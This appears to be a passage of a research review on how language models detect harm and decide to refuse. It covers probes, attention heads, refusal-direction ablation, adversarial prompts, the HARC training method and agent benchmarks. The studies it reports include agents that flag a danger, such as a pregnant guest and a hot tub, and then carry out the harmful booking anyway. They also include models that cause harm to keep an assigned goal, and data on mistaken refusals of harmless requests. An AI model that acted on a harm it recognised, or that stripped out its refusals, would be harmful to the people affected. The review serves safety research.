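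Reblitz-Richardson has not run the swap on the reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B, so the evidence that its refusals use harmfulness is weaker and comes from the overlap between directions. A different experiment changed the model's written reasoning before it answered. After an added argument that a harmless request was harmful, the model refused in all 7 cases. After an added argument that a harmful request was acceptable, it complied in 6 of 10 cases, and in 5 of 10 when Reblitz-Richardson repeated the test.

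These samples are small, but they show that GPT-OSS can reach opposite decisions from the same reading of the request. Later reasoning can't alter the activation at the last instruction token, so any harm signal there was the same whether the model then refused or complied. The added reasoning may have changed how the model later judged the request, or the model may just have followed the conclusion it supplied. Either way, the model's refusals use information that comes after the request.

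Reblitz-Richardson suggests that models whose refusals use less moral content may also reverse them more easily. However, OLMo, Llama and GPT-OSS differ in size, developer and training, and any of these could explain the pattern. Training one base model in several ways would test the suggestion better.

### From a trigger to a refusal

The swaps measure what information reaches the decision, but not which parts of the network carry it. Frank looked for those parts in *How Alignment Routes*, using 120 pairs of matched prompts in three models. In Qwen3-8B, which has 1,152 attention heads, a signal for politically sensitive content forms at layers 15 and 16. A head at layer 17 then attends to the sensitive word, whereas on a control prompt with the same grammar it attends to punctuation.

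Frank describes this head as a trigger. It ranks only 292nd among Qwen's heads in direct contribution to the output, but several later heads depend on it. These amplifier heads strengthen the refusal signal while attending mostly to formatting tokens rather than to the sensitive word. Frank found a similar arrangement in Phi-4-mini and Gemma-2-2B.

Frank measured a trigger's effect by swapping its activation between the two prompts in a pair. The first column of figures below shows how much of the difference between the model's responses disappeared when the sensitive prompt received the control's activation. The second shows how much of it appeared when the control received the sensitive prompt's activation.

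| Model | Difference removed | Difference created | Later heads weakened without the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.13% | 0.34% | 5 of 6 tested |
| Phi-4-mini | 3.37% | 3.31% | 3 of 5 tested |
| Gemma-2-2B | 8.45% | 1.34% | 2 of 3 tested |

The individual effects are small and hardly show up in behavior. With its trigger head removed, Phi refused 32 of 33 harmful requests, down from 33. Removing ten heads spread across several layers reduced this to 8. In Gemma, even removing a larger group of heads changed only 1 of 30 refusals. The trigger seems to be one part of a distributed mechanism. Frank also screened nine other models for candidate triggers, but did not test whether later heads depend on them.

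OLMo's refusal signal also comes from many components. Reblitz-Richardson found that the most important head supplied 11.7 percent of the refusal-specific contribution from attention, and that it took 67 heads to reach 80 percent. None of the ten most important heads simply copied the harm signal. A single refusal direction can therefore carry the combined output of many components, which is another reason that a one-dimensional control need not be simple.

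Chu, Sun and Weng (2026), in *From Detection to Refusal*, provide separate evidence that detection and refusal components are linked. They compared prompts that differ by one word, such as a request about making a bomb and the same request about making a model, and classified attention heads that attended more to the harmful word as detection heads. They also identified refusal heads and MLP neurons that contribute to the refusal direction while the model writes its reply. Removing the detection heads weakened the refusal heads more than removing random heads did, and removing the neurons weakened them even further.

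This method is biased toward the narrow view of what information refusal uses. If two prompts differ by one word, heads that respond to that word will stand out, while a component that assesses the user's purpose from the whole request may not. Frank's matched prompts could have a similar effect. The results are good evidence that attention to alarming words contributes to refusal, but poor evidence that it is the only factor.

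The trigger head also can't use information that forms in later layers, so a model might eventually represent a prompt as sensitive and still not refuse. Frank presented prompts in an encoded form and found that the detection signal was much weaker at the trigger head's layer. In Phi, the signal later rose above its level for harmless prompts, but only in layers after the trigger. That later signal could also just reflect decoding.

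*Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* gives the MLP layers a larger role. The researchers changed the output of early attention layers, which shifted the final refusal signal. Restoring later MLP outputs to their original values removed much of this shift, and more than restoring later attention outputs did. A reasonable explanation is that attention brings information about harm to the template tokens and MLP layers turn it into a tendency to refuse.

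In six reasoning models, the same study found that harmfulness could be read from the activations throughout the written reasoning, while support for refusal jumped at the start of the answer. The jump is weak evidence of when the model decides to refuse. The study measures refusal by how strongly the activations favor words that open a refusal over words that open a helpful reply. In the middle of the reasoning, the next word is usually neither, so the measure would stay low even if the model had already decided to refuse.

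### Equal detection, different responses

If post-training links detection to a response, models trained differently should respond differently to the same detected content. Frank's companion study of political censorship, *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, is a useful test of this because models from different developers handle the same questions very differently.

Frank found that probes detected political sensitivity about equally well in four models that responded very differently. Qwen2.5-7B produced propaganda, GLM-4-9B answered accurately, most of DeepSeek-R1-7B's Chinese-language replies contained propaganda, and 59 percent of Phi-4-mini's were evasive. A fifth model, Yi-1.5-9B, also represented political sensitivity but refused none of the political prompts in English and about 6 percent in Chinese. It seems to have learned to detect the subject without learning to change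 its response much.

The response can also change within one model family. On Chinese political prompts, the refusal rate fell from 25 percent in Qwen3-8B to zero in two Qwen3.5 models. The newer models answered, but their answers were rated at the top of the study's scale for slanted content. Measuring only refusals would miss this form of censorship.

Frank also removed the direction for political sensitivity to see whether it controlled these responses. The paper describes the result in GLM, DeepSeek and Phi as accurate answers without censorship, but the change was small. Out of 32 replies, accurate ones rose from 15 to 17 and evasive ones fell from 6 to 4. In Qwen3-8B, the same kind of intervention often made the model confuse historical events, such as describing Pearl Harbor when asked about Tiananmen. The direction in Qwen evidently carried knowledge of the subject as well as a tendency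 to censor it.

Political sensitivity differs from harm, and most of the models Frank compared represent the two with nearly perpendicular directions. Still, the study makes it plausible that detecting harm could also lead to a refusal, a misleading answer or no reaction, depending on post-training.

Kompella and Mahajan compared languages within one model, Sarvam-30B. They found that the harm direction is nearly the same in English and five Indian languages, but refusal is less reliable in the Indian languages. They suggest that the difference arises later in the network. Sarvam is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of many small networks, called experts, at nearly every layer. At layer 11, five to seven of the ten experts most associated with harm in English were also in the top ten for each Indian language. At the last layer, the overlap was zero to two experts,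 about what chance would produce.

Adding the harm direction once did not affect the output in these languages, but adding it again for every token the model generated made Sarvam refuse 65 percent of the harmful requests it had previously answered. The same steering made it refuse only 4 percent of harmless requests, and a random direction of equal size produced refusals about 13 percent of the time. Adding the harm direction worked best in layers 5 to 10 and much less well from layer 12 onward, which suggests that the refusal decision depends on harm information from the first half of the network.

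Kompella and Mahajan conclude that the language gap is not a failure to detect harm. That may be too strong, because the harm signal was weaker in the Indian languages, where the averages for harmful and harmless requests were only 22 to 25 units apart, compared with 37 in English. A probe can adapt to a weaker signal in a way that a refusal mechanism with a fixed threshold can't. Strengthening the signal brought back refusals, which fits this explanation as well as theirs.

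Qwen3-30B-A3B, an unrelated model, showed the same gap in behavior. It complied with 28 percent of harmful requests in the Indian languages and 7 percent in English. The experts associated with harm again diverged in layers closer to the output.

### From specific harms to refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Nearly all of these experiments used open models with at most 30 billion parameters. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced refusals in a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They replaced the model's MLP layers with a network of 30 million more interpretable features and traced which features led to a particular word. They could then check the result by suppressing some of those features in the original model. They started with the word "I" because Claude's refusals usually begin with it.

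Claude refused to write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia because mixing them produces a toxic gas. It will write an advertisement for either product alone, so the refusal must depend on what the model knows about the combination, not just on the product names.

Lindsey and colleagues found two main groups of harm features. Features in the first group respond to particular dangers, such as a backdoor in a computer system, and are active mostly on the kind of text used in pretraining. They activate features in the second group, which respond to many kinds of harmful request, typically in a conversation between a person and an assistant. The second group then activates refusal features. When the team trained its feature network on pretraining text alone, it found very few refusal features. The team therefore suggests that the model learns about many separate harms in pretraining,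 and that fine-tuning connects them to a general signal and then to refusal.

In this arrangement, refusal can use a narrow, general "harmful request" signal that still summarizes a great deal of knowledge, which makes the choice between a narrow sign of harm and broad understanding less clear. If OLMo works in a similar way, swapping moral content late in the process might barely affect refusal because the model has already condensed what it needs into a sign of harm. The OLMo result would then be evidence against the idea that refusal uses moral judgment directly, but not against the idea that it depends on extensive knowledge of what is dangerous. The bleach example is evidence only of knowledge of chemistry, which is different from a moral assessment.

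The findings on Haiku also fit poorly with the idea that harm and refusal are represented at separate positions in the prompt. Haiku's "harmful request" features often activate on the line breaks after the user's request, where researchers usually measure refusal in small open models. Harm information may therefore be present at both positions, with its general form appearing later.

Lindsey and colleagues found several dozen features that consistently contributed to refusals across 200 harmful prompts. The features formed loose groups with different meanings, which the team considers a sign that refusal involves something more complicated than a single yes-or-no classifier.

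The method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts the team tried, and the published examples are the successes. It also takes the model's attention patterns as given, so it can miss harm signals that work by changing what the model attends to.

A plausible trace of one refusal may not explain a similar one. When Haiku refused a direct request about a weapon, the refusal depended on features for making the weapon, and not just on its name. In the April issue of *Circuits Updates*, Chen and Lindsey (2025) followed up with a request that spelled the name in an unusual way. Haiku refused again, but they found no features specific to making the weapon. It also refused a harmless question about detecting the weapon when the question used the same spelling. They could not trace the cause because their features failed to capture much of the relevant activity. They speculate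 that the spelling resembled attempts to get around refusals that Haiku had seen in training. If so, Haiku's refusals can depend on a request's content in some cases and its spelling in others.

The results suggest that refusal in larger production models depends on many inputs and several stages rather than a single trigger. Frank compared four pairs of models, each pair from the same generation but different in size, with models of up to 72 billion parameters. In every pair, the most influential attention head had a smaller effect in the larger model. Larger models may use more components to decide whether to refuse, in which case studying any one component would reveal little about what information the decision uses. Models that reason before they answer may also use arguments they generate while reasoning, as GPT-OSS seems to. Developers could repeat the matched-request experiment on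 their own models. A model that reliably refuses harmful requests would be a better subject than OLMo, because researchers could see whether changing a request's moral content changes the model's reply.

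## Whether recognizing harm changes what a model writes and does

A model that starts to answer a harmful request still has to write the rest of its reply, and an agent may have a dozen steps left before it does anything that hurts someone. If concern about harm is integrated into the model's reasoning, it should still affect behavior at this stage, whereas a mechanism that only decides whether to refuse would have no further effect.

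### Harm signals during the reply

Chua and colleagues looked for harm and refusal signals in the activations of the reply itself. They averaged the activations over a reply's first 32 tokens and compared harmful answers, harmless answers and refusals. (To get harmful answers from models that would normally refuse, they ablated the refusal direction.) This gave them two new directions at each layer:

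reply harm direction = mean(harmful answers) − mean(harmless answers)

reply refusal direction = mean(refusals) − mean(harmful answers)

In Llama-3.1-8B, the harmfulness and refusal directions from the prompt are closest around layer 12 of 32 and nearly at right angles in the late layers. At layer 27, each still roughly matches the corresponding direction from the reply. In Qwen-2.5-7B, by contrast, the two prompt directions are far apart through most of the network, with cosines of 0.05 to 0.17 and no strong peak in the middle layers.

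The team then measured these signals for three kinds of adversarial prompt that had succeeded in getting harmful answers. In Llama, at layer 27, the results were:

| What the prompt weakens | Harm signal in the prompt | Refusal signal in the prompt | Signals in the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal only | Active | Suppressed | Both strong |
| Harm only | Below the level for harmless requests | Active | Both strong |
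| Both | Near the level for harmless requests | Near the level for harmless requests | Both weaker |

Llama complied with prompts that weaken only the harm signal, even though its refusal signal was active. Qwen also complied with the prompts that weaken a single signal in Llama, although both of its signals were at moderate to high levels. These results are hard to square with a gate, which should refuse when its signal is active. The signal may have been too weak to cross a threshold, or the direction may pick up something besides refusal. Chua and colleagues think the prompts that weaken only the harm signal resemble educational or safety-minded writing, which would explain the low harm score. Such writing might also raise the refusal score without making refusal more likely.

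Chua and colleagues conclude that models recognize harmful content while producing it, even when they did not recognize the request as harmful. This conclusion may be too strong, because the reply harm direction comes from comparing harmful text with harmless text, and the two differ in subject as well as in harm. A model writing accurately about a poison has to represent the poison, whether or not it recognizes the text as harmful. Harmless replies on dangerous subjects, such as an account of a historical poisoning, would be a useful control. The team also measured each kind of prompt at the token where its signal peaked, which makes the signals look stronger than at a typical token.

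The refusal signal in harmful replies is even harder to interpret because the harm and refusal directions for replies overlap. At layer 27, their cosine similarity is 0.27 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen. Harmful answers differ from harmless ones along the harm direction by construction, so they also score higher along any direction that overlaps with it. Harmful text could therefore seem to carry a refusal signal even if the model had no tendency to stop writing it.

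Even so, a signal related to harm can clearly be detected in these replies, as it can in the requests that the detector Latent Guard classifies, yet the models keep writing. Chua and colleagues suggest that the signal comes too late to change a reply that the prompt has already started.

*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* provides evidence that chat models can still refuse after they have begun to comply. The researchers disabled at most about 0.001 percent of the parameters in three models, choosing those that supported harmful answers but mattered little for ordinary tasks. The altered models could still recognize harmful requests and explain the risks, and they went back to refusing when a reply had already begun with compliance. They also refused more harmless requests, so the researchers infer that some of the disabled parameters normally suppress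 refusal.

A late refusal is therefore possible, but other parts of the intact model seem to work against it. The study also found that when the altered models could not refuse, they gave fewer harmful answers and often produced incoherent text instead. Recognizing harm and writing harmful content seem to rely on partly different mechanisms, so it is less surprising that a model can do both at once.

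### Training the two signals to rise together

Chua and colleagues' training method, HARC, tries to ensure that the harm and refusal signals are both active whenever a request is harmful. For each harmful prompt, it adds a penalty to the quantity that training minimizes:

penalty = max(0, 0.5 − h) + max(0, 0.5 − r)

Here h is the cosine between the activation at the last instruction token and the harmfulness direction, and r is the cosine between the activation at a post-instruction token and the refusal direction. Each part of the penalty is zero once its signal reaches 0.5. If h is 0.6 and r is 0.1, the penalty is 0.4, all from the weak refusal signal, so training strengthens that signal. For harmless prompts, the penalty grows when either signal is positive.

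HARC applies similar penalties to the reply, so that a model that fails to recognize harm in a prompt might still recognize it while writing. It also trains the model to write refusals to harmful requests and to keep its answers to harmless ones close to the original model's.

The table shows the effects on four models. Harmful compliance is a judge's average rating, from 0 to 1, of replies to four kinds of adversarial prompt. Mistaken refusals are measured on XSTest, a set of harmless requests that models tend to refuse, and ability is the average score on several standard tests.

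| Model | Harmful compliance before | After | Mistaken refusals before | After | Ability before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.430 | 0.092 | 10.9% | 3.5% | 0.668 | 0.670 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.632 | 0.133 | 9.1% | 2.6% | 0.714 | 0.717 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.618 | 0.064 | 4.8% | 6.5% | 0.793 | 0.795 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 0.523 | 0.148 | 0.4% | 3.5% | 0.798 | 0.785 |

Harmful compliance fell by a factor of about 4.7 in the two smaller models. Mistaken refusals became rarer in those models but more common in the two larger ones. On another test of mistaken refusals, the rate rose in every model except Qwen-2.5-7B, and in Qwen-2.5-72B it rose from 2.7 to 14.8 percent.

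Much of the gain in safety came from training that didn't involve the coupling. Chua and colleagues also trained versions without the penalties, which learned only to refuse harmful requests and to keep their harmless answers unchanged. On three of the four kinds of adversarial prompt, Llama-3.1-8B's average score fell from 0.492 to 0.233 with this simpler training and to 0.120 with the penalties added. The simpler training therefore accounted for about 70 percent of the improvement in Llama-3.1-8B, and about half in Qwen-2.5-7B.

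The penalty also adds two separate requirements without making one signal depend on the other. A model could satisfy both by learning to raise each signal on prompts like those in its training data. A direct test would be to strengthen only the harm signal in a HARC-trained model and check whether the refusal signal rises more than it would have before training. In the smaller models, results improved least on prompts that weaken both signals, from 0.350 to 0.290 in Llama and from 0.417 to 0.340 in Qwen. This is consistent with HARC mostly strengthening a response to harm that the model already registers.

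HARC is designed to resist adversarial prompts. Chua and colleagues did not test it against direct removal of the refusal direction, but they found that fine-tuning Llama on about 160 harmful examples undid HARC roughly as fast as it undid ordinary refusal training. HARC therefore doesn't show that coupling the signals creates an integrated concern. It trains refusal, so even a completely successful version might only give a thin gate a more reliable input.

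A HARC-trained model could also look integrated merely because the training brings the harmfulness and refusal directions closer together in the layers it targets. Ablating one direction would then remove more of the other, so if the model's harm judgments got worse, that might just reflect the new overlap.

### Marked as dangerous and answered anyway

Li and Harris (2026), in *SafeDepth*, came across the gap between recognizing harm and refusing while studying models that skip some of their layers to save computation. Skipping layers can make a model less safe. On one set of harmful prompts, the full Llama-3-8B gave harmful answers 8.3 percent of the time, while a version that skips layers did so 41.7 percent of the time.

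A probe on the last token of the prompt detected harm well by layer 16, with an AUROC of 0.946. Of 200 harmful prompts, 62 registered as dangerous at layer 20 but still led to harmful answers. These answers appear to come from a layer-skipping model, so the figure is a poor guide to how often the intact Llama would do the same. The figure also does not show how often the same danger signal led to a refusal.

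Skipping a single later layer could reverse the model's decision. In one case, the model refused to write a fake news report but wrote it when layer 21 was skipped. Such reversals were uncommon. Skipping one layer turned six refusals into harmful answers and left 170 other refusals unchanged.

Li and Harris made the layer-skipping model use all of its layers either while it read the prompt or while it wrote the reply. Full computation during reading cut harmful answers from 41.7 to 9.6 percent, while full computation during writing cut them only to 36.4 percent. This suggests that a model mostly decides whether to refuse before it writes its first word. However, the comparison is slightly biased against full computation during writing, because the model still had to rely on what it had stored about the prompt while skipping layers. Full computation during reading also made the model much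 more likely to refuse harmless requests, at 27.6 percent compared with 12.0 percent.

Li and Harris also copied the last token's activation at layer 16 from a prompt asking for a tutorial on exploiting security flaws into one asking for a tutorial on repairing them. The reply began by claiming that the model couldn't provide tutorials, then outlined how to repair the flaws. A random change of the same size had no such effect. In this one example, a sign of harm changed how the reply opened but hardly affected what the model did.

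### Agents that flag a harm and then cause it

A computer-using agent can respond to a harm by refusing, asking the user a question, or choosing a safer option. In *SEAM*, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tested agents on everyday office tasks in which no single page reveals any danger. In one task, a colleague asks for a spa session for a woman named Mei Lin. One page gives the hot tub's temperature as 40°C, and another mentions that Mei is pregnant and should avoid water above 38°C. The agent has to connect the two facts before it confirms the booking.

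Each harmful task has a harmless twin, in which the tub might be at 32°C. Another version keeps the harmful booking but has the user mention the problem in one sentence. For four models that Zhou and colleagues tested with and without written reasoning, the table shows how often the agent went through with the harmful action:

| Model | Harm only on screen, no reasoning | Harm only on screen, with reasoning | User states the harm, with reasoning |
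|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 78.0% | 51.9% | 2.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017 | 70.9% | 17.5% | 1.1% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 75.6% | 40.4% | 5.0% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 91.6% | 47.3% | 1.6% |

These agents completed more than 90 percent of the harmless versions of the tasks, so they were able to do the work and weren't declining at random. They also nearly always opened the page that contained the crucial fact about the person.

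To test whether the models recognized the harm, Zhou and colleagues showed them the pages from each task together and asked whether to proceed or stop. With reasoning, the models said to stop on 90 to 97 percent of the harmful tasks and on only 9 to 15 percent of their harmless counterparts. As agents, the models carried out 18 to 51 percent of the harmful actions. In 81 to 89 percent of those cases, they had said to stop when asked.

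That last range is less damning than it sounds, because the models flagged nearly every harmful task as one to stop, so most of the harms they went on to cause were bound to be flagged ones. Comparing the flagged tasks with the missed ones is more informative. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, with reasoning, went ahead with 48 percent of the harmful tasks it had flagged and 93 percent of those it hadn't. Only 29 tasks were unflagged, and the flagged harms may have been more obvious. Still, the difference suggests that the model's judgment has some effect on what it does, but far too little to reliably prevent harm.

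The team also paused DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the page where its next click would confirm the booking and asked it whether the action should go ahead. This lowered the rate of harmful confirmations by only 5.3 percentage points without reasoning and 11.5 points with it.

The effect of asking the agent depended on where it had read about the person's condition. When the fact was on the current page, the agent said to stop in 29 to 45 percent of harmful cases, and harmful confirmations fell by 17 to 27 points. When the fact was in an earlier email, the agent said to stop in 2 to 14 percent of cases, and asking had almost no effect. With reasoning, agents usually followed the judgment they had just stated, confirming the booking in only 14 of the 66 cases where they had said to stop.

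The agents' limited memory probably contributed to this. The setup kept their earlier replies and actions but only the three most recent screenshots, and it discarded their private reasoning after each step. An agent could work out on one page that a booking was dangerous and, a few pages later, no longer have that reasoning or the screenshot that prompted it.

The most capable models did much better. Claude Opus 5.5 never carried out the harmful action. It stopped and named the risk in 90.3 percent of harmful tasks, nearly always after opening the page with the relevant fact, but it also did so in 16.0 percent of the harmless twins. GPT-6.1-sol on its low-effort setting caused harm in 3.6 percent of runs and completed 83.6 percent of the harmless twins. Some other settings of these companies' models avoided harm partly by not finishing tasks.

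A thin gate could still explain why an agent stops halfway through a task, because the agent's work consists of many short replies and the gate could act at the start of any of them. Actions other than stopping are harder to explain this way. With reasoning, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017 booked a safe alternative in 9.2 percent of the harmful tasks. It avoided the harm in those cases without declining anything, as one would expect if it had a broader concern about harm.

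### Reasoning that notes a harm and moves past it

Models that reason in writing sometimes mention a danger and then give reasons to help anyway. In *HarmThoughts*, Kakkar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 1,018 pieces of written reasoning from four open models and labeled each of the 56,931 sentences by its role. One label covers sentences that acknowledge a need to refuse but override it, another covers sentences that justify helping by assuming the user has an innocent motive, and a third covers warnings followed by the harmful content.

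However, the models didn't usually arrive at harmful content this way. In about 70 percent of the traces that reached such content, the five preceding sentences neither mentioned safety nor gave an excuse for going ahead. The traces average about 56 sentences, so the count would miss any concern a model raised earlier. Still, in most of the harmful reasoning, the models don't seem to recognize a harm and then struggle over whether to go ahead.

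The collection can't show how often noticing a harm leads a model to refuse, because Kakkar and colleagues sampled only traces that an earlier project had rated harmful or partly harmful. Some of the labels also depend on what the model does next. A sentence warning that something is illegal counts as acknowledging a risk if the model then refuses, but as a superficial warning if it complies. Using the superficial warnings as evidence that the model never took the risk seriously would therefore be circular.

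In *SEAM*, reasoning about the harm was much more common. At its default reasoning setting, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017 stated the conflict in 81 to 87 percent of the runs in which it caused harm. In one run, the agent wrote that an MRI scan would be dangerous for a patient with a pacemaker, called it "a potential safety issue", and booked the scan.

A model's written reasoning may not reflect what drives its actions, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge, so such a passage doesn't show that the model weighed a harm and decided that it didn't matter. The sentence about the pacemaker could have had no effect on the next click, or the model could have booked the scan for a reason it never wrote down. A better test is to change the reasoning and see whether the decision changes. GPT-OSS reversed its decisions when a researcher added arguments to its reasoning. The same experiment on *SEAM* would show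 whether these agents' warnings affect their actions.

### Explaining the gap between judgment and action

Agents might recognize harm but ignore it when deciding what to do, as the psychopathy comparison would suggest. This explanation fits two agents trained specifically to operate computers. OpenCUA-32B carried out 82.2 percent of the harmful actions when the danger was only on screen and 71.6 percent when the user stated it. UI-TARS-1.5-7B did no better when the user stated the danger. The explanation fits the general models poorly, because their rates fell to 22 percent or less once the user mentioned the harm.

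The general models also seem to treat harm as more serious than breaking an ordinary constraint. Zhou and colleagues replaced some of the health limits with spending limits and had the user state them. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash broke the spending limits in 61.0 percent of runs without reasoning and 38.5 percent with it. It broke the matching health limits in 7.8 percent and 1.5 percent of runs, respectively. A model that gave harm no weight should not have shown so large a difference, although spending limits are more negotiable and the agent often told the user that it had exceeded them.

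Weak judgment explains much of the models' failure when they don't reason. When Zhou and colleagues showed the models all the pages but didn't let them reason, the models classified 62 to 73 percent of harmful tasks as ones to stop, but also 38 to 44 percent of the matched harmless tasks. Models that distinguish the two this poorly can't be expected to act on the difference. With reasoning, the same models judged the tasks well, so their remaining failures need another explanation.

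The best-supported explanation for those failures is that agents don't bring the relevant facts together when they act. This explains why having the fact on the current page has a strong effect. It also predicts that agents should mishandle facts unrelated to harm, and they did. When a spending limit appeared only on screen, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash broke it in every run without reasoning and in 92.6 percent of runs with reasoning. It broke health limits, which do concern harm, somewhat less often, in 82.3 percent of runs without reasoning and 52.6 percent with it.

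A drive to finish the task could also outweigh a concern about harm. Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, examined this kind of competition in Qwen2.5-32B. They asked the model which of two goals would be worse to lose and which of two harms would be more severe, and used many such comparisons to give every goal and harm a score. Then they presented conflicts in which the model could keep a goal only by causing a harm. Roughly,

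preference for causing the harm = a + b × importance of the goal − c × severity of the harm

where a, b and c are constants fitted to the model's choices. This simple sum explained more than half of the variation in conflicts that Jaipersaud and Creager had held back from the fitting. Severity counted against the harmful choice, and a more important goal could outweigh it. A gate that responded only to harm would ignore the goal, so these results fit better with harm as one consideration among several.

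The choices were single-token answers to short hypothetical prompts, which are very different from an agent's actual work. Still, they almost perfectly predicted which action the model took when it could use a tool immediately afterward. In longer simulated tasks, the model seldom caused harm, but mostly because it never reached the decision. A harmful-action rate of 10 percent could mean that an agent always reaches the decision and takes the harmful action a tenth of the time, or that it reaches the decision in a fifth of runs and takes the harmful action in half of those. The second agent would be much more worrying if it became more competent, because it would reach the decision more often.

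This kind of competition explains the results of *SEAM* less convincingly, because the goal there is usually something like a spa booking, which agents should have given up easily if they weighed goals by importance. They might instead have a general tendency to finish whatever they start. But adding one sentence that told DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash to check for problems before each action lowered its harmful actions by about 22 points, both with and without reasoning. That reminder doesn't make the task less important, so at least some of the failures probably happened because the model didn't check for problems.

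Measuring the harm signal inside an agent just before it confirms a dangerous booking would help distinguish these explanations. If the signal is missing, the agent has failed to carry the facts forward or to combine them. If the signal is strong and the agent confirms anyway, either harm has little effect on its decision or something else outweighs it. Changing how much the task matters would help show which.
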